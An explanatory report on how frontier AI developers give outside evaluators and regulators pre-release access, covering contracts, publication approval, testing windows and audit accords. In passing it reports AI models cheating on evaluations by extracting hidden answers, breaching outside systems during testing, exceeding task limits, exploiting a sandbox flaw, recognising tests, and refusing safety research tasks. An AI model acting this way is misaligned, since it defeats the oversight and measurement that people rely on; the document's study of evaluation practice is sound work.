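# What outside evaluators and regulators are told about AI models before release

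## Who tests AI models before release, and when

Before releasing a new AI model to the public, its developer may let outside evaluators examine it. These include non-profit research groups, government institutes, hired security specialists and university researchers. They mostly look for abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and for signs that the model acts against the intentions of the people running it. This testing focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which are built by a small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

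Evaluators depend on those companies for access to their models. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies share their private models voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side."

### From training to general release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a convenient example because the company published dates and reasons for most of the steps.

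In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and in post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant with particular habits. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. These copies are called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Developers also make a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic took most of its published results from the final snapshot, but used earlier snapshots to describe some misbehaviour and the helpful-only version for some tests of catastrophic risk. A few more weeks of training can improve an ability or remove a bad habit, so a result from an early checkpoint is only a rough indication of what the released model will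 be like.

Staff then start using the model. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before giving staff wide access to an early version, the first time it had held such a review. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got that version on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published its test results on 7 April.

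Some of the dangers from an AI model begin before its release. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) could sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that a test just before launch comes too late for any of these, though METR still thought such tests were probably necessary. Events have since supported the argument. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote in response to the wider trend that public deployment was no longer the important barrier for harm. However, the earlier an evaluator starts, the less the version it tests resembles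 the final product.

Most outside testing still happens late, when the developer has a release candidate, the version it plans to release unless a problem is found. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test its cyber skills, its potential for manipulation, its usefulness for weapons and the risk of losing control of it. At this stage a developer has little time to retrain the model, but it can still adjust the post-training, delay the launch or release the model to fewer customers. It can also tighten the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a deployed model will do for users.

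Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work, because in testing it had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company also published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. It was Anthropic's first system card for a model it was not selling generally.

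Anthropic later explained that it could not make a model in this class generally available until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. In June 2026 it released a successor as Claude Fable 5, which has added safeguards and is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for trusted partners. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the safety of the public version depends heavily on its filters.

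The last steps of a release can go much faster. OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra over its cyber capability, but when the model launched in September 2026, paying ChatGPT users got access within days of a limited set of organisations, according to The Next Web (2026). Developers can also change a model after general release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes developers retraining models, or altering them to cut running costs, without giving outsiders early access to the new version. Earlier test results may then no longer apply to the model in use.

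### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do, or help a person do, something gravely harmful. A typical target is Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which a model meets if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Separate tests of the safeguards address whether ordinary users could get that help from the finished product. Propensity, the model's tendency to misbehave when nobody has asked it to, is also distinct from dangerous capability.

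The methods range from automated question sets to uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. Developers also ask specialists for their judgement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company invited biology experts to try their own scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only version of GPT-5. The experts then scored how far its guidance would move a motivated novice towards competent work.

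A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, software tools and sometimes further training. Because elicitation is never complete, the worst behaviour that testers find is, as Brundage and colleagues put it, only a lower bound on what the model could do. Developers can also fail to elicit a model's full abilities. Anthropic admitted that oversights it found late in its own testing had put it at risk of underestimating Mythos Preview.

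OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. When a model gets the maximum score, evaluators cannot use that benchmark to determine whether another model is stronger.

Even a test on which models could still score higher can give an unusable result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.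 It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in capabilities.

### The outsiders and what they want to know

The best-known specialist evaluators are mostly non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It is funded by donations and accepts free use of models from AI companies, but not payment. It mainly tests models on long software and research tasks, because a model that could do AI research unaided might rapidly speed up the development of its own successors. Apollo Research tests for scheming and deception. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo found a much lower rate of falsified data with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio works on biological risk,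 and OpenAI has used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test as evidence about new models.

The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which focus mainly on national security and public safety. The UK institute tested the hacking skills and alignment of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, although Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations in the model's *System Card* (2026). According to Futurum Group, the institute also found that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its assigned task in a minority of cases, going as far as simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the instructions spelled out the limits. In the US, Executive Order 14409 now provides for voluntary early access to models with strong cyber capabilities.

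Contracted red-teamers, from firms and groups such as Gray Swan, Haize Labs and FAR.AI, search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They can need a different kind of access than capability testers do. Someone measuring a model's abilities wants a version without filters and a large query allowance. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone checking whether a company would notice an attacker who spreads a harmful project over several accounts is better off with no special treatment.

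Academic researchers tend to have broader interests, including whether a popular test measures what its makers think it does. Most outside evaluators, including academics, get only the access that any customer gets, so much of their work has to wait until the model is public. Regulators want to know whether a developer has followed the law and its own published safety policy, and they work largely from documents. They also pay for outside expertise. For example, the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, pays METR for technical advice on loss of control.

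### What a developer gains and risks

The clearest benefit of outside testing is that it can find hazards in time to fix them. Brundage and colleagues report that both government institutes have identified safety problems before release that developers then fixed. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner noticed the model using a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment built for the test, to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model rates the incident as low in severity. Outsiders can also improve the developer's own methods. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it deliberately trained copies to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Most outside groups lack the equipment to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked them to review the method and changed the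 final procedure after their comments.

Outside testing can also give a developer credibility with customers, officials and the public, though a developer can get more credit from a test than the test supports. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment that risk from automated AI research was low. METR's contribution to the same document included a note that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

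But sharing a model before release risks leaks. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and anyone asked to test one can infer that a launch may be close. In its contracts with evaluators, OpenAI treats unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

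Testing before release also takes staff time. Anthropic has said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own staff, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Politico in 2024 that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Part of the difficulty seems to have been temporary, because keeping an unreleased model running for outsiders is much easier once engineers have finished rebuilding the systems that serve it.

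### From pledges to practice

The first evaluations on METR's list are of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, when METR was still ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. In July 2023, seven American companies pledged at the White House to do internal and external security testing of their models before release. That November, after a summit at Bletchley Park, the British government announced that leading developers would let governments test models early, although the published statement on safety testing did not commit any company to anything specific. In Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they would consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer.

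In the first half of 2024, the leading developers rarely used outside evaluators for dangerous-capability tests. METR's list has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024, and the August entry concerns GPT-4o, which had been available since May. Google DeepMind was a partial exception. It let outside groups query a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and turn its safety filters down or off. Some of those groups worked on it full time and others for one to three days a week.

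By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI regularly gave METR or government institutes access to major new models before release, sometimes with the model's reasoning visible or its safeguards removed. Such access was still largely voluntary, came mostly from a few developers, and seldom began more than a few weeks before launch.

### The model, information and time

A developer can give an evaluator access to some version of the model, information about it, and time to test it. Access can range from sending the model questions to inspecting its weights. Information covers what no outsider could learn by querying the model, such as how the developer trained it or what went wrong when staff used it. Time limits how much of either an evaluator can use, and several testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now got days instead of the weeks they once had. They often had to share a single connection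 with other testers, and the number of queries was capped.

For METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 in late summer 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to the model, with its reasoning visible, for 10 business days. Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member who tracks AI research capabilities. METR ran a few tests of its own, but based its conclusions primarily on what Anthropic had told it and what it already knew about earlier models.

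## Agreeing the terms: confidentiality, payment and the right to publish

Before an outside evaluator gets an unreleased model, it normally signs a contract with the developer. The contract can cover what the evaluator will test, how it must protect the model, whether the developer pays for the work and what the evaluator may publish. The right to publish causes the most argument, because developers usually want to read a report before the public does, and some contracts let them block its publication.

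### What a contract covers

The scope of the test is the easiest term to write down. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend that an evaluator record a plan before testing that names the question, the version of the system, the methods, the evidence needed for a conclusion and the length of access. The evaluator would document and justify any later change. If the developer then supplied less than planned, the evaluator could show exactly what was missing.

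Security duties fall mainly on the evaluator. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. The most restricted level includes what an unreleased model can do, which company made it and when the evaluation will take place. Only the researchers directly involved have this information, and only they can query the model or read its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and METR makes a secret copy of its testing code for each evaluation. These rules reduce the risk of leaks but probably also mean that fewer colleagues can check the work.

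The non-disclosure terms determine how much of the work can become public. In November 2025, OpenAI published what it described as illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. In one excerpt, the tester keeps the right to use its work for research and academic publication, as long as the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval before publication. The broad definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs and any work the tester created by using those models. It also covers the terms of the contract, so a tester may need permission even to tell readers what it agreed to.

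Another excerpt is less restrictive. Most information stops being confidential after two years, although trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The tester can also publish results in non-commercial research if they come from the version of the model that OpenAI has made generally available. Results from any other version remain confidential even after the ordinary product is released. This includes results from some of the most useful tests, which use a helpful-only model or an early checkpoint.

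The tester may disclose what a law or court requires, after trying to limit the disclosure. The published excerpts contain no exception that lets a tester warn a government about a danger when no law requires the warning.

### METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a "note on independence". METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff also had to review and approve the report. In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that these staff were checking for confidential information and intellectual property, and were not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

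The informal understanding was narrower than both OpenAI's general policy and its legal power. OpenAI says its general policy is to review outside publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, and a dispute about accuracy can easily become a dispute about a conclusion. METR warned readers that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

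This power affected some findings more than others. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that was by then public, and anyone can repeat a capability test once a model is on sale. But METR also commented on how well OpenAI notices misbehaviour by its models, relying partly on incidents that OpenAI had described to it. METR found them reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour. If METR had found the same incidents alarming, it would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish any conclusion based on the confidential details.

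METR had accepted the same condition for its report on GPT-5 in August 2025. At that time, METR noted that no other report on its website had needed such approval. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had redacted, in a comment on the forum LessWrong:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", a set of statements that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
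- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list at least lets readers judge for themselves how much each redaction matters. The missing reasoning extracts make it harder to check METR's interpretation of the model's behaviour. The missing checklist wording may matter more, because a small change in wording can alter what a company has confirmed.

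### What the Frontier Risk Report told readers about redactions

In early 2026, METR tried terms that gave developers less control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date to give them notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

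The report includes a one-sentence statement from METR that, except where the text notes otherwise, none of the redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. If METR had thought a redaction was highly relevant, it would have issued a "qualified" statement, as a financial auditor can give a qualified opinion on a company's accounts.

In the statement, METR gives its judgement that the hidden material would not change the overall picture, but does not say how much it took out. METR admitted that deciding what was relevant enough to mention was subjective, and that some interesting details supporting its key claims had been removed without a note.

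Companies could also leave the pilot silently until they approved the use of their non-public information. The report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether others joined and left.

METR also said that its need to stay on good terms with the companies had given it a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but the missing comparisons are a greater loss because a customer or an official might well want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safety practices.

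These terms did not become METR's standard arrangement with OpenAI. The GPT-5.6 Sol report, which needed OpenAI's approval, came after the pilot.

METR has also reviewed a developer's own risk reports. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the redactions in the public version. This gives the public some protection against misleading redactions, because an outsider has read the missing text and can comment on it.

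### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models or both, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts the free use but not the payment, and also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest that it could not remove.

Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, people should not help evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its shares, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it. The Forum last updated the standard on 4 December 2025, and METR's *Careers* page lists it among those METR has contributed to. The rule covers people who would profit from a good result, but not an organisation that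 owns no shares and needs the developer's goodwill to get the next model.

Kalkar and colleagues think it is a mistake to let developers choose and pay their own evaluators. They compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results removes the incentive to please the developer within a single contract, but a lenient evaluator may still be more likely to get the next contract.

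Their alternative is a compulsory fund that developers would pay into, with an independent administrator choosing and paying the evaluators. The authors note that drug companies in the United States already pay fees towards the government's review of their clinical trials. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, a rule based on American restrictions on financial auditors.

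Unpaid evaluators avoid the problem of repeat business, but they rely on donors and still need access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations and marks most of them as partnerships with a developer. The three marked as having no company involvement all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR needed no developer's approval to publish those, but it does such evaluations only after a model's release.

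### The auditors in the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would embed independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that, within days, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter setting conditions for the arrangement. Anthropic also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluation.

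On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new legal duty, but Trump described it as morally binding.

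The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then it should also form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. It has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, so an auditor who starts on time may have no company standards to audit against for the first month.

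Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitment on the White House's list is only to hire an auditor. It does not specify which models, records or staff the auditor may examine, or whether the auditor may publish anything, and it does not mention testing before release. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm to review its internal procedures, without letting outsiders test its next model.

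Publication was already in dispute by then. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises the Reuters story, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators. OpenAI defended its cuts to reports as protecting confidential information.

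### The argument over developer review

Supporters of developer review argue that it gives evaluators access to more information. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's unedited chain of thought and accounts of incidents inside OpenAI. A company that could not stop an evaluator from publishing such material would have good reason to withhold it. METR largely accepts this argument. It said it was "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property, and it supported trying evaluations without the extra friction of formal oversight. Review can also catch factual errors, since the developer knows things about the model that an evaluator could not discover in a short test.

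These are good reasons for a developer to read a draft and ask for specific cuts, but weaker reasons for it to have a right to block conclusions. METR's pilot suggests that developers will sometimes share a lot without that right. METR said the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. However, the companies could still leave silently, and some might have refused to take part without that option.

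The main objection to approval rights is that they let the developer block publication of unfavourable findings. The developer has the strongest motive to do this when a finding is serious and a launch is close. It can also block findings that other outsiders cannot reproduce because they are based on confidential material.

METR's experience so far is somewhat reassuring. METR says that neither OpenAI review changed its conclusions. It has also published criticism of a company that gives it access. In early 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

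But published reports are a biased sample. If a developer blocked an entire report and the contract's terms were confidential, outsiders would probably never find out. Even METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol, which included the warning, needed OpenAI's approval.

For the same reason, the public usually cannot tell why a model was released without an outside report. The developer may never have invited an evaluator, may have pulled out halfway through the evaluation, or may have refused to approve the report. The evaluator may also have run out of time. Only some of these explanations suggest that anything is wrong with the model.

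### Clauses that would answer the objection

Better contracts could solve much of this problem. A contract could list the kinds of information a developer may remove, such as trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It could state that the evaluator's overall conclusions about risk are never confidential. METR's informal understanding with OpenAI would then become a term METR could enforce. The contract could also give the developer a fixed period, perhaps the week METR used in its pilot, to identify passages for removal. After that, the evaluator would be free to publish.

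The evaluator should also have the right to say that it removed something, what kind of material it was and whether any conclusion depends on it. Sato's list for GPT-5 shows that an evaluator can do this without revealing the secret. The evaluator should also be free to disclose the approval terms and any early end to the work, so that a company could not withdraw in secret. Developers might object that news of a test can reveal an upcoming launch, but the contract could delay any announcement of the test until the model is public.

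Some disagreements would remain, such as whether a particular result is a trade secret. Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral arbitration authority with binding powers to settle disputes over access, and a separate panel of experts for disputes over findings. The record of the assessment would show any disagreement that the panel could not settle. The company and an oversight body would both receive the full report, and the public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. A developer could then keep sensitive details from the public, but others would still know about a bad result.

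Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. They would tie hired auditors' payment to completed stages of the work, never to their conclusions.

Developers and evaluators could write the terms on redactions, deadlines and early withdrawal into their next contract. The arbitration authority and the oversight body would take longer, because someone has to set them up and give them power over the companies. Until then, a developer with a right of approval can still make the final decision about what counts as confidential.

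## Release dates and testing windows

After agreeing a contract, an evaluator has to plan around the developer's schedule. It needs to know when it will get a working model and when its results are due. It also benefits from knowing the planned launch date and whether later checkpoints will arrive, because it may want to keep time free to test them. An evaluator that expects only three days mostly has to run tests it already has, whereas three weeks would give it time to build new tests for a new kind of model.

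### What evaluators learn about the schedule

GPT-5 has the fullest public record of a testing schedule. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had six days to act on METR's results. The dates appear in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's online collection of quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025, METR got its first checkpoint on 4 November and had preliminary findings ten days later.

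Records like these show when things happened but rarely include what the developer had promised beforehand, so outsiders know little about how firm the dates were. An evaluator that tested for one week may have planned to, or it may have planned for three weeks and lost two because the model arrived late. Anthropic gave a hint when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, describing the arrangement with its outside testers as "fairly short notice", according to miclchen.

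Developers have commercial reasons to keep a launch date vague. A rival that knew the date could bring its own launch forward, and customers might put off buying the current model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators working with several companies are a particular worry, since they could pass on knowledge without meaning to. Developers may also not know the date yet. They may still be training the model, or their own tests may turn up a problem, as when OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over its cyber capability.

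A developer could protect an evaluator's testing time without revealing the launch date by promising a set number of days, counted from when the evaluator has a working model. If the model arrived late, the evaluator's deadline would be later too.

### Documented windows in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Older system cards offer some support for this. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, and testers of GPT-4o had access to early versions for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. However, many of these testers were individuals probing the model by hand, some only occasionally. METR's structured tests of the o1 models in September 2024 were already short: miclchen lists 12 days for o1-mini and 6 for o1-preview.

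The table below covers launches from February 2025 to September 2026. Many rows rely on research by miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to do it, spot-checked the results and advises readers to check the original sources. METR's report on GPT-4.5, copied on Longterm Wiki, confirms that METR got an earlier checkpoint a week before release. The launch date of GPT-5 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from the developers' system cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

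| Model and launch | Evaluator | First access to launch | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | not stated | most of the work in one week | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | one week | at most 7 days | Longterm Wiki; miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | not stated | 15 days, or three weeks | miclchen, quoting OpenAI and METR |
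| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | three weeks | miclchen; OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | under a week | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | not stated | two weeks | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 11 days | 8 days | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
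| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | not stated | one-week window | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | not stated | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | not stated | one-week window | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | not stated | Anthropic; miclchen |
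| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | not stated | 8 days | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, late summer 2026 | METR | not stated | 10 business days | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | not stated | 3 days | OpenAI |

The two middle columns can differ a lot. An evaluator that gets access seven days before launch has less than seven days to test, because it has to set up its software first and deliver its results while the developer can still use them. CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, so red-teaming may have taken up less than half of the window.

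The two figures for o3 may describe the same period. OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it had taken "only three weeks", which contain 15 working days. OpenAI's answer in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) fits both figures. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 was more than two weeks. The next option was more than three weeks, so exactly three weeks would have fallen into the same category as 15 days.

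The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks in the same survey but declined to name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them about it. The published windows may therefore not be typical. They also leave out evaluators that got no access. Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

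METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so these figures don't show a steady decline. But several of the shortest windows are from 2026, which fits testers' comments to Axios that July that they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had.

### Measuring the windows against 20 business days

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, suggests that at least 20 business days of evaluation is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, gives the same number but describes it as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. Twenty business days is about four weeks, close to the 30-day period in the American scheme for early government access.

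GPT-5 comes closest to meeting the standard. METR first had access on 10 July, and exactly 20 weekdays passed from then to the day before the launch. But METR's testing took three weeks, about 15 working days, and it had its preliminary results on the seventeenth weekday. Whether GPT-5 met the standard depends on whether the testing window ends when the evaluator reports or when the developer launches the model. Ending it at the report is fairer to the evaluator, since results that arrive on launch day are too late to affect the decision.

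No evaluator in the table had 20 business days of testing. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. The UK institute had at most five weekdays with Sonnet 4.5 before its launch, and three with Opus 4.6.

Some of these models may not have needed the full period. An evaluator that has already tested a model's predecessor can reuse its software and compare the results. That argument is hard to make for GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. Apollo had access to it for three days, with a high query allowance and visible chain of thought for only two of them. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how easily others could monitor the model during long tasks, and noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

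Extra time mainly lets evaluators correct their tests. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with longer windows can design methods for the particular model, find faults in their tests and run them again. This makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that the model does not have.

Models are also harder to compare when testers have different amounts of time with them. In one of Anthropic's own trials, experts used a model to help them plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. The group using Opus 4.6 had three days and scored 0.52 on average, while the group using the older Opus 4.5 had four days and scored 0.61. Anthropic said the extra day may account for some of the difference.

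### The testing of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, after giving at least three outside groups early access to look for serious risks. Anthropic's system card covers all three groups, one of which did not reach a conclusion.

The UK institute had three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. It examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally, and found no sabotage. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5.

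Other results made the absence of sabotage harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, while the two older models did so in about 11%. But when the institute showed it one real and one simulated conversation and asked it to tell them apart, it picked out the simulated one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. A model that can recognise a test might behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The institute listed this as a limitation, and added that it had tried only a small number of sabotage scenarios and no other routes to harm.

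CAISI had one week to test the model. With partners elsewhere in the US government, it studied whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and useful ideas in a national security context. Anthropic's card describes this work but gives no results.

Apollo Research got an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and another the following Monday. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks about being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment, and in a joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic warned readers not to count Apollo's work as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

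Anthropic launched the model 12 days after Apollo first got access to it. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. More time alone would not have solved the problem, because Apollo also needed a way to test a model that recognises tests. But Apollo could have started to develop one in that time, and Anthropic could have waited for the result.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi argued that three days is enough only for limited automated tests. He worried that Anthropic would remain interested in outside testing only if evaluators could finish that quickly. He still thought releasing the model would probably have been fine if it had gone through proper testing. This seems reasonable. Nothing in the outside tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was too dangerous to release, but they were too short to add much to Anthropic's own assessment.

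METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was fuller, but it came in March 2026, about a month after the model went on sale.

### From days to test runs

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator access to a model on a Monday morning and wants results by the following Monday morning, which leaves five working days. The evaluator spends Monday connecting its testing software and checking that the software records the model's answers correctly. It keeps Friday for reading transcripts and writing the report. Automated tests can run overnight, so the evaluator has 72 hours for them, from Tuesday morning to Friday morning.

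The number of tests that fit into 72 hours depends on the developer's usage limits. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators of o3 had higher limits than ordinary customers, but still had caps. With a hypothetical cap of one million tokens a minute (tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), an evaluator could use up to 4.32 billion tokens in that time.

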